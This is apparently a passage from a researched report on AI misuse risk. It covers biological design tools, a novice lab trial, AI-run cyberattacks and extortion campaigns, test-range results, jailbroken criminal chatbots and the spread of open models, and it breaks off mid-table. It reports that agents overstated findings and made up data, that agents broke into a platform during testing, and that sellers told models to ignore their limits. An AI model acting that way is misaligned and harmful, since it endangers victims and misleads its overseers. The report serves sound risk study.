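"Design" also covers tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Chan and colleagues distinguish predicting what a protein does, improving an existing protein, designing a new one, generating a whole genome, and producing a living organism from that genome. Making a dangerous organism is a further step, because a new organism is not necessarily harmful. To cause a pandemic, an organism would have to multiply in people, spread between them and make them ill.

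An attack succeeds only if every step does, so better design cannot raise the overall chance of success above the chance of completing the other steps. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting a working design and, with that design, a 1% chance of completing everything else. The overall chance is 0.1%. A tool that guarantees a working design raises this tenfold, to 1%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has good estimates of either probability.

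Many attackers would not need a new design. Dangerous pathogens already exist in nature, and chemists developed the best-known chemical weapons decades ago, including the nerve agent that Aum Shinrikyo released in Tokyo. A design tool adds little for someone content with a known agent, but a chatbot's advice on the remaining steps could be more useful.

Design tools matter more to someone who wants an agent more dangerous than the known ones. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, creating the dangerous new organisms people fear would require such tools. NTI's *Statement on biosecurity risks* describes an especially damaging scenario in which a sophisticated attacker designs, produces and releases an agent significantly more dangerous than anything in nature. According to the statement, this could do as much damage as COVID-19, or far more.

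In the risk formula, chatbots would mainly raise N, the number of people able to make an attempt, and s, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Design tools could raise h, the harm from one success. The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes lowering the barriers to entry from raising the ceiling of harm.

A chemical does not spread by itself as a pandemic pathogen does, so the harm from a chemical attack also depends on how much of the substance the attacker can make and release.

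### What researchers have designed so far

The best-known warning comes from a chemistry paper, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022). The researchers took a model for finding medicines, which normally avoided molecules it predicted to be toxic, and made it favour them instead. In under six hours it listed about 40,000 candidates. These included known toxic agents as well as new molecules, as Chan and colleagues note, and nobody made any of them.

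The experiment needed no general intelligence and very little time, and it showed how easily a medical tool can be turned to a harmful purpose. The length of the list is less informative, because the candidates' toxicity was only predicted. Nobody knows how many would be as poisonous as predicted, or how many a chemist could make. The known agents on the list suggest that the predictions had some validity, but an attacker who wanted a known agent did not need the model to find one.

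In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) used two models, Evo and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They then made the viruses. Chan and colleagues report that 16 of them worked and had sequences substantially different from known ones. Bengio and colleagues describe the study as the first time generative AI had designed a whole genome, but stress that the virus infects bacteria, not humans.

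This is much stronger evidence than a list of molecules because the designs passed a physical test, but they are still far from a human pathogen. King and colleagues based their designs on one small virus, and a later analysis cited by Chan and colleagues found that Evo 2's working designs stayed close to known sequences. Researchers can also quickly and safely test whether a virus kills bacteria. No comparable test shows whether a new virus would spread through a human population, so a designer would have to rely much more on predictions.

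The US National Academies' report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) finds that biological AI models still have a limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. Bengio and colleagues report that some models can generate designs for pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents. These findings are compatible because a model can generate a design that is incorrect.

Design tools might also help an attacker get past the software that DNA manufacturers use to check orders for anything dangerous. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found that this software missed some proteins of concern after AI tools had redesigned them. They disclosed the problem responsibly, and revised software was substantially better at detecting the redesigned proteins. In a later test of four screening systems, some of the updated ones could detect proteins of concern, but the researchers warned that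 progress in protein design would soon require stronger screening.

This result concerns how someone obtains material, which comes after design. It shows that a defence can fall behind when design tools improve, and that people can repair it once they know about the weakness. It doesn't show that any criminal has used a redesigned protein.

### How many tools there are

The most widely cited survey, which Chan and colleagues summarise, found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Almost as many came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The survey assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of these, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, and 61.5% of those it classified as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

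The figures come from the *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, published in September 2025 by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the research organisation RAND Europe. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the counts behind the percentages. The index rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning each should get a closer look. The 61.5% is eight of the 13 Red tools. If one of those eight had been closed, the figure would have been 54%.

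Even eight freely available tools of high concern could matter a great deal, since one might be enough to cause serious harm and nobody can recall the copies. The researchers rated 23% of the 57 tools Red, but they chose those 57 because they were the most advanced. The other thousand or so are probably less worrying on average, so the survey doesn't show that 23% of all biological tools are dangerous, let alone 61.5%.

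The total varies slightly by version, but this does not affect the ratings. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a presentation of the same project, counts 1,131 tools in the same 76 countries.

The assessment considered how available a tool was as well as what it could do, so an open tool was more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable closed one. This partly explains the large share of open tools in the Red group. Chan and colleagues also report a more informative finding, that the survey showed no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. Developers did not seem to be keeping the riskier tools more closed than the rest.

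A tool can be rated Red even if no one has misused it and it has good uses. RAND says several of the Red tools can help with tasks such as predicting which mutations might let a pandemic pathogen escape people's immunity. Public health agencies want the same predictions so they know which variants to watch for. This makes it difficult to restrict the tools without slowing useful research.

Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools. As a precaution, the developers of Evo 2 left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers later restored some of the missing knowledge through further training. The retrained model had only a modest ability to recognise variants that evade immunity, so the precaution may still have been worth taking, but it did not stop people who had the expertise and wanted to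 undo it.

Zakaria adds that developers can build many of these tools with modest computing power and public data. A rule that applies only to very large models would miss many of them. The 57 advanced tools alone came from 24 countries.

### A trial with beginners

Most studies of how AI could help someone make a biological weapon have tested only planning or knowledge. Chan and colleagues summarise an OpenAI experiment in which 100 people worked on questions about creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 produced at most a mild improvement, which could have been due to chance. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model. Both studies used models that are now old. The trial that found a fourfold gain in accuracy for beginners is more recent, but its participants did all their tasks on a computer.

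Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such an advantage carries over to a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The chatbots ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

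The main test had three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes. Together they modelled parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to work out which of the available materials to use.

Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the group without chatbots (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The chatbot group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions.

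Other results also pointed to a small benefit. Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the chatbot group completed the step. They then used a statistical model to combine the results from all the tasks, and estimated that chatbots made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that chatbots made success less likely. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

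The trial found no significant difference, but so few people completed the three tasks that it could easily have missed a real effect. If chatbots had doubled the odds of completing them, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, it would still have missed the effect about one time in four.

The trial is evidence against very large effects. Before it began, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the chatbot group would complete all three tasks. They overestimated how well beginners would do and how much AI would help them. Over time, participants with chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were useful, while those without them became more convinced that they were missing out. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single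 chatbot.

The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. It had no authority over the design, and the assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

### What the trial leaves open

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The participants were honest volunteers who had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to obtain materials without attracting attention, which made the trial easier than a real attempt. It may have been harder in another respect, because the participants could use their assigned tools only during sessions, while someone planning an attack could study at any hour for as long as necessary.

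The trial also tested general chatbots from mid-2025, and two newer models arrived before it ended. Hong and colleagues mention that specialised AI assistants for biology have since reduced errors in analysing sequences and writing laboratory instructions. Newer systems might give beginners more help, and beginners might also get better at using them, but nobody can calculate the size of either change from this trial's results.

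The trial provides almost no evidence about experts using design tools, because it tested access to chatbots and all its participants were beginners. A trained biologist already knows how to grow cells, so a tool that doesn't help with this could still help a great deal by producing a better design. Expertise also makes it easier to ask precise questions and notice wrong answers. Chan and colleagues expect experts to gain mainly speed and breadth. They expect states, which are already capable, to gain proportionally less, but point out that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when specialists and advanced equipment are available.

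A small group of experts could therefore account for most of the risk. Suppose there are a million beginners, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success if they attempt an attack, and 10,000 specialists, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance. If members of both groups are equally likely to try, the specialists contribute 100 times as much to λ, the expected number of successful attacks. Doubling the specialists' chance of success would nearly double λ, while doubling the beginners' chance would hardly change it. These numbers are invented, but they show why a reassuring result for beginners doesn't establish that the overall risk is low.

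### Two readings of the physical bottleneck

On one reading, a lack of hands-on skill keeps most people from making a biological weapon, and AI has not changed this much. The history of weapons programmes supports this reading, because well-funded scientists repeatedly failed for lack of practical experience. AI also made beginners about four times as accurate on the computer tasks, while the best estimate of its benefit in the laboratory was a factor of 1.4. The two studies measured different things, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they fit a pattern that Chan and colleagues see across the research, in which AI helps mainly with digital work.

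If this is right, specialised models will mostly speed up the part of the work that was not holding attackers back. They might even create more work, because many AI designs fail and someone has to make each one to find out whether it works. A person without a good laboratory would gain little from having more designs.

Others think the barrier was never that high, or that AI is already lowering it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that current models already increase the danger. Chan and colleagues summarise the paper as arguing that the need for hands-on skill is overstated, and as showing that leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, also thinks chatbots and open biological tools can help replace practical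 knowledge that used to take decades to acquire.

The trial measured whether beginners could follow guidance successfully, not whether the guidance was accurate. Other evidence suggests that models have some practical knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts at solving problems with virology experiments. But participants in the trial who could use o3 did not do much better than those without it. This may be because the experts who wrote the study's test questions knew what information to include, while a beginner whose experiment has failed may not know what to tell the model.

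The details of the trial give some support to the view that manual skill is not the main obstacle. Growing cells takes manual skill and careful observation, which people usually learn from someone more experienced. Yet more than half of the beginners without AI succeeded, far more than the researchers had expected. They had much more trouble assembling DNA, which depends partly on choosing the right pieces and materials. When participants asked the chatbots for help with this, the chatbots often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials.

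That part of the failure was digital, and newer systems may make such mistakes less often. Chan and colleagues cite a later benchmark in which every AI agent tested scored above the median human expert at designing DNA fragments. If wrong answers from AI caused many of the failures in 2025, a trial with today's models could turn out quite differently, even if the participants were no better at hands-on lab work.

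Automation could also reduce the need for people with laboratory skills. In the same benchmark, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly in three experiments. Another system, BioMARS, used AI agents and a two-armed robot to grow cells about as well as people do by hand. These were single, well-defined procedures in laboratories that already had the equipment. An attacker would need to buy such a robot or get access to someone else's, and a company that runs experiments for customers might notice what the attacker was asking for.

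General-purpose AI is also making the design tools easier to use. The Frontier Model Forum cites tests from June 2026 in which AI agents could choose and operate several biological tools, at least for the initial tasks. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer that he expects researchers to send their questions to agents, which will run a set of narrow tools and explain the results in plain language. The need for expertise to use a design tool would then be a weaker barrier to misuse than it is now.

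Improvements in design and in the rest of the work multiply. In the earlier example, perfect design raised the chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. If AI also raised the chance of completing everything else from 1% to 10%, the overall chance would be 10%, a hundred times the original. A specialised model that seems almost harmless while laboratory work is difficult could therefore become much more dangerous if that work became easier, even if the model did not change.

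For beginners, the first reading has better evidence, from a randomised trial in a real laboratory. But that evidence is more than a year old, and progress in automation and DNA design since then favours the second. For trained people with design tools, neither reading has had a proper public test. Researchers could use Hong and colleagues' method to run one, by giving trained biologists harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones and randomly assigning some of them design tools. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers in this field sometimes withhold findings that are too sensitive, so the results might never become public.

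## Cyberattacks and the move from special tools to general agents

Almost all the work of breaking into a computer network happens on computers, so AI could in principle do every part of it. An intruder has to find a weakness, get in, work out how an unfamiliar network is organized, reach something valuable and then profit from it. Because these tasks are very different from each other, hacking is a good test of how much narrow AI can do.

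For years, specialised software did some of the work of a cyberattack and people did the rest. Researchers trained models on leaked passwords to predict which ones people choose, and built others to write personalised messages to get people to click a link. Other systems searched programs for flaws. In 2016 DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, held a contest in which seven systems found and repaired flaws without human help, on a simplified operating system built for it. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a contest against leading human teams and finished last.

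None of these systems could attack a company by itself. A guessed password is of little use until someone works out what the account gives access to and what to do there. Skilled people therefore linked the tools, interpreting the output of one and choosing the next. Criminals who lacked some of these skills could buy them. Microsoft (2026) describes a criminal economy of specialists, in which access brokers, ransomware operators and password-stealing services depend on one another.

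### How general agents took over the joining-up

A large language model can do much of the work of connecting specialised tools because most of what happens on a network can be shown as text. The model can read a tool's output, write a short program, interpret an error message and try something else. In an agent, the model picks an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action. The specialised tools are still used, but an agent can now run them as a person used to.

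The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers in the last quarter of 2025 were using AI mainly to speed up their work on research, deceptive messages and malware. The November edition described attackers moving on to systems of several agents that work with little supervision.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, shows the same trend in 289 published cases since 2023. In all 27 cases from 2024, AI only assisted a person. It did part of the attack itself in 13 of 80 cases in 2025 (16%) and in 79 of 177 in 2026 up to 17 November (45%). The database includes only published cases, and just 57 of the 289 were reported by two or more independent publishers. Some of the rise is probably due to security firms having more reason to write up cases where AI acted on its own than cases where it improved someone's English.

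### One operator and seventeen victims

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes the best-known case of one person doing a team's work. The attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, to steal data and extort money from the data's owners. According to OODA Loop, the attacks hit at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies. The Japan Times (2025) reported ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000.

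Anthropic's two descriptions of the AI's role don't quite match. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In its written report, the company said that the hacker had used AI as both a consultant and an active operator, for attacks that would otherwise have been harder and slower. The written description would still be accurate if a person had done much of the work. Anthropic gave no baseline in either, so we can't tell how many of the 17 organisations the hacker would have breached without Claude.

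Klein was describing what a sophisticated individual can now do alone when he compared the operator with "a team of sophisticated actors". The case is therefore better evidence that AI can replace accomplices than that it can replace skill. Replacing accomplices still matters a great deal, because any recruit might go to the police.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) reports that a criminal with only basic coding skills sold ransomware that AI had written. His customers still had to get into a victim's network to use it.

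### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a user with far more resources. The company called the group GTG-1002 and attributed it with "high confidence" to the Chinese state. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and Claude Code automated 80–90% of the intrusion work.

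Anthropic's full account was more modest than that percentage suggests. The company confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, and Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so people had to check its work.

Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that investigators normally share, so others could not check the attribution or the percentage. Yann LeCun accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does benefit when customers believe its models are powerful, though it was also admitting that spies had used its product. It has since partly addressed the complaint about evidence by including technical traces for several cases in its September 2026 report.

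The 80–90% figure, if it is right, measures the AI's share of the work. It doesn't show that the group could have managed without people, because an operation stops if nobody chooses the targets, however little work that takes. The figure is more useful for estimating volume. If staff time was the only limit, people who do 10–20% of the work on each intrusion can run five to ten times as many intrusions as before. That increases the scale at which a state that already had hackers can operate, but it doesn't show whether a small group could do the same.

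### What the 2026 reports add

By September 2026, Anthropic had found attackers in every class it investigated working the way GTG-1002 had. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a single French-speaking activist targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The campaign ran for a month on stolen access to AI, so other people paid for it and the activity appeared under their names. In another, a Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates targeted roughly fifty organisations.

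The attackers in the hacking cases needed only Anthropic's ordinary general-purpose models, and none used its most capable models, which have extra safeguards against such use. In most of the operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack directly, while people chose the targets and looked through what it had stolen.

Anthropic's cases only partly support its conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". One of the two undergraduates had interned at a security company, and with Claude's help the activist built custom tools and exploited a previously undocumented flaw. These people were less skilled than a state's hacking unit, but they were not beginners. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases and warns that they aren't typical of misuse.

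The FBI makes a stronger claim about beginners. Its alert of 13 November, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), warned that a freely available agent platform lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. Criminals had used the platform since at least August. The quoted summary does not include the number of offenders or describe their training, so it is hard to tell how many beginners have succeeded.

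Other governments have begun to confirm cases. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that Switzerland has counted its first five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. These figures don't show how often such attacks succeed, because victims are more likely to notice and report the ones that work. India's national computer emergency team warned of attackers who used AI to trigger unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

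### Whether any attack has been fully automatic

Several companies have announced a "first" in AI cyberattacks, but they mean different things by it. Microsoft's annual report dates the first documented automated extortion attack to early July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). Yet in September, Google had still not seen an attack that was fully autonomous from beginning to end, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

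In November, Google reported a fully automated AI cyberattack. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that watched for security fixes in widely used software, worked out the flaw each one revealed, and attacked sites that had not yet installed the fix. The stolen data suggested that the targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google inferred from comments in the code that the hackers spoke Russian, but did not name a group or state.

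Otto writes that no human took part at any stage, but this may go further than Google's findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* covers the same report and says that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks in the next three to six months. Both accounts can be right if the system found and exploited flaws without supervision but did not complete a sophisticated intrusion on its own. People with bad intent had still built the system and started it. The agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing in July had no malicious user, so that incident was not misuse.

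Attacks that use AI agents can still depend heavily on the human hacker. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agent looked for targets, gathered tools and launched attacks without supervision, but the damage that Unit 42 could confirm came from systems the hacker exploited by hand.

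Many of the attacks are also fairly ordinary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* reports that Microsoft's researchers found more speed and scale but no new attack methods. Some stages that used to take days now take minutes. Speed alone can still be serious, because systems stay vulnerable until people install a fix.

Finding new flaws is harder than using known ones. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first attacker the company had found using a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google may have stopped that attack before it began. Otto reports that Google later counted 22 zero-days that attackers had exploited in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average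 of eight per month in 2025. Google's count doesn't separate out the flaws that AI found. After one pair of security fixes in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work.

### What a test range measures

Published cases depend on what investigators notice. A test range, which is a simulated network built for practice attacks, gives a more controlled measurement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a range that takes 32 steps to take over. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available early to selected defenders, became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version did so in 6 of 10 attempts in May. The fact that both versions could finish is more important than the improvement between them. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck, since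 two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

According to Help Net Security's account of Microsoft's report, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has also taken control of a simulated company network in 32 steps, and open-weight models trail by about seven months on such tasks.

The simulated network had no defenders to notice intruders, so an agent lost nothing by being conspicuous. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google's analysts found current attack agents give up stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces. A test without defenders therefore hides one of the agents' main weaknesses.

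Even a small chance of detection at each step greatly lowers the success rate of a 32-step attack. Suppose an agent takes over an undefended network 60% of the time, and defenders have a 5% chance at each step of detecting and removing it. The chance of getting through all 32 steps undetected is 0.95³², or about 19%, so the agent's overall success rate falls from 60% to about 12%. The 5% is an invented figure, and real attacks vary in length.

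An attacker with an agent can try many networks, however. If the chances of success are independent, an attacker who targets ten networks like this one has a 71% probability of taking over at least one. Real attackers can also seek out the worst-defended organisations, and one that never checks its alerts may not differ much from the test range. The Institute's results are therefore a poor guide to what would happen at a well-run bank but a better guide to the risk from criminals who will accept any victim.

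### Chatbots sold to criminals

Some sellers advertise AI that they say they built for crime, but many of these products have turned out to be repackaged general models. If they were truly specialised, they would be good evidence that narrow AI is enough to cause serious harm.

WormGPT, the first criminal AI service to become famous, went on sale in 2023. It ran on GPT-J, a general-purpose open-weight language model from 2021. In 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks examined two later services that used the same name. One ran on Grok and the other on Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, and in both cases the seller had added instructions to ignore the model's usual limits. In February 2026, Google's analysts reported that another supposedly custom-built criminal AI relied on several outside models, including Google's Gemini.

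Buyers were mostly paying for a chatbot that would not refuse their requests. This can be worth money to a criminal, but it adds no ability that the underlying model lacks. A seller could make a model somewhat better at hacking by training it further on malicious software, but would still need to start from a general model.

Claims about which model such a service uses are also unreliable. Anthropic describes a group that offered cheap access to Claude, secretly passed customers' requests to a different model, and stole the customers' account details to sell to other resellers. If a criminal service does depend on a company's hosted model, the company can cut off its access, which is not possible once a model has been downloaded.

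### How much is left for narrow AI

A hacking agent can be a general agent rather than narrow AI even if its owner built it only to break into networks, because that one aim involves many kinds of task. In one operation, the agent might have to read a manual, repair its own code, make sense of an unusual database and write a believable email. Mythos, for example, is a general-purpose model that is very good at cybersecurity, although Otto calls it "a cybersecurity-focused model", which makes it sound like a specialised tool.

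The specialised part of these agents is the software around the model, which provides instructions for dividing the work and controls which tools the model can use. Anyone can download several such frameworks. Without a general model, they could not interpret results or decide what to do next.

Generality also helps because networks differ, and nobody has a large set of training examples from the particular one an attacker wants to enter. Specialised training therefore doesn't work well, but a general model can read the documentation and work out how the network is set up. Anthropic found that unusual set-ups, which used to give their owners some protection, have become easy for attackers with AI to understand.

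Capable teams could do serious damage long before language models existed, and narrow tools remain dangerous in their hands. In the risk formula, these tools mainly raise s, the chance of success, for people who could already attempt an attack. A general agent can also raise s, and it raises N, the number of people able to try, by doing work that would otherwise require more people. When the attackers are a small group, general agents are therefore the greater danger in this field. The claim that narrow AI is enough holds for single stages of an attack but not for the whole attack.

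If a small model trained only for intrusion could take over the Institute's 32-step network, that would count against this conclusion. So far, the attackers that Anthropic and Unit 42 have described chose general models, even though a specialised model would presumably be cheaper to run and easier to hide.

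## How the tools spread, and what rules on AI models can stop

The general models that hackers use began as expensive products that only a few companies could build. Most new AI capabilities start that way and later reach people with far less money. The developer may publish the model's weights, or someone may steal them. Other developers can compress the model to run on a cheaper computer, or train a smaller one on its answers, a method called distillation. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further for a chosen task. Even if none of this happens, training an equally good model gets cheaper every year.

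### Why capabilities get cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give two reasons for the falling price. Chips carry out more operations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same result. The performance p that a developer gets for a training budget of i dollars is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h turns dollars into operations and f_a turns operations into performance. Both improve over time, so the savings multiply.

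In the figures they cite, the operations AI chips perform per dollar doubled about every two years, and the operations needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends would halve the training cost every six and a half months, or cut it about 160-fold over four years. The actual fall was slightly larger. Training a model to label 93% of a standard set of pictures correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

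Pilz and colleagues describe two effects. The access effect lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more people can afford it. In the risk formula, this raises N, the number of people able to attempt a harm. The performance effect increases the performance a given budget can buy. The companies with the largest budgets therefore stay ahead as others reach their earlier performance, and they are usually the first to reach new capabilities, including dangerous ones. AI companies' investment in computing also rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021.

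A developer's lead is worth less when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a bigger budget could hardly improve them and smaller developers caught up. Many harms that need only narrow AI probably have a ceiling too. For example, once a fake photograph convinces everyone who sees it, a better image generator can't make it deceive more of them.

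Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in expensive models, but specialised models can also be an exception. The researchers point out that AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took in the same year. A university laboratory could be the first to build a dangerous tool that takes so little computation to train.

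Open release spreads a capability faster than falling prices do. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. If language models became cheaper as fast as image recognition did, that cost would take about nine years to fall to $1,000. When a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to pay for the training.

### How far behind open models are

The research organisation Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January, on an index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model had been clearly better. The lag grows to six months if the open model has to score higher than the closed one, rather than just be hard to tell apart from it.

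The true gap may be even larger. Epoch explains that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. Companies with closed models also keep some of their best models unreleased. The lag varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows that open models are about seven months behind on a test of furniture assembly.

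In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a measurement for hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones and finds a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 was four months behind and DeepSeek's model five. On the simulated network that takes 32 steps to take over, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's model did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that was not a leading model even when new, so the four-to-seven-month range understates its lag on that test.

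It is unclear whether the gap is still closing. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a longer lag for a newer model, GLM-5.3. But that figure uses Epoch's index of hacking ability, which is a different measure from AISI's, so it does not show that the gap has widened.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows that a model with a low average score can still succeed at a difficult attack. AISI tested it jointly with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it averaged 32% on a test of exploiting known flaws in a web browser, compared with 76% for the leading US models. It never gained full control of the target, while the US models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws. But in one of ten attempts at the 32-step network attack,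 it took over the whole network, which no model had done before April 2026.

Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that one attempt at the simulated network costs $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who cares mainly about the number of attempts might prefer DeepSeek V4-Pro, even though it is the weakest of these models.

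These lags all concern general-purpose models. They matter less when an older or smaller model is already good enough for a particular harmful use, because bad actors don't have to wait for the next release.

### What ten old chips can do

In the position paper *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, examines how small a model can be and still do damage. He first measured how quickly models are shrinking, using published results for over 5,000 open language models. He averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions. For each of several average scores, he then tracked the size that marked off the smallest quarter of the models that reached it, so that one unusual model could not skew the result.

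The model size needed for an average score of 35% fell roughly tenfold in a year. At that rate, a score that once took 70 billion parameters would take 7 billion a year later, few enough to run on a good laptop. That year probably ended in spring 2025, since Puri last consulted many of his sources that May. The best model on the list averaged 52%, so 35% was not an outstanding score.

Puri then estimated the computing an attacker would need to reproduce four kinds of campaign, three of them modelled on particular cases:

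- a fraud by email against a company with about 1,000 employees, based on one that cost the real company over $46 million in 2015
- 65,000 posts by a network of fake accounts, the scale of a campaign around the Brexit referendum
- about 100,000 fake nude images
- a live telephone conversation in a cloned voice.

He measured how much work a V100, an older data-centre chip, had to do for each post, picture or few seconds of speech, and multiplied this by the size of each campaign. He repeated the calculation many times with different assumptions about the models and the content, then widened the resulting range by a factor of ten in both directions. Even at the highest estimate, ten V100s were enough for any of the campaigns. Ten second-hand V100s would cost a few thousand dollars.

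A lack of computing power is therefore unlikely to stop any of these campaigns, but they might still fail. Puri assumed that attackers would use models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and he says it is not completely proven that these are good enough for the job. He acknowledges that developers may tune models to do well on tests without making them more useful. The estimates also cover only producing the content. For the email fraud, for example, he assumed that the attacker already had access to the company's email accounts. Similarly, an attacker who matches the number of posts in the Brexit campaign will not necessarily change anyone's vote.

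Puri cites an experiment in which a model with under a billion parameters made fake faces that people recognised as fake only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Together with the finding that small models can write persuasive messages, this makes his assumption about size reasonable for a single picture or message. The assumption is weaker for a live telephone call, where the model has to respond sensibly to whatever the victim says.

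Puri also asked whether governments could set limits on computing low enough to stop such campaigns. He estimated the computing behind five ordinary uses of AI and concluded that each needed more computing than any of the campaigns. The table converts his estimates to single operations and adds a rough calculation for the Brexit-sized campaign. The calculation assumes posts of 75 tokens (words or parts of words) and a model with 7 billion parameters that does two operations per parameter for each token.

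| Task | Operations |
|---|---|
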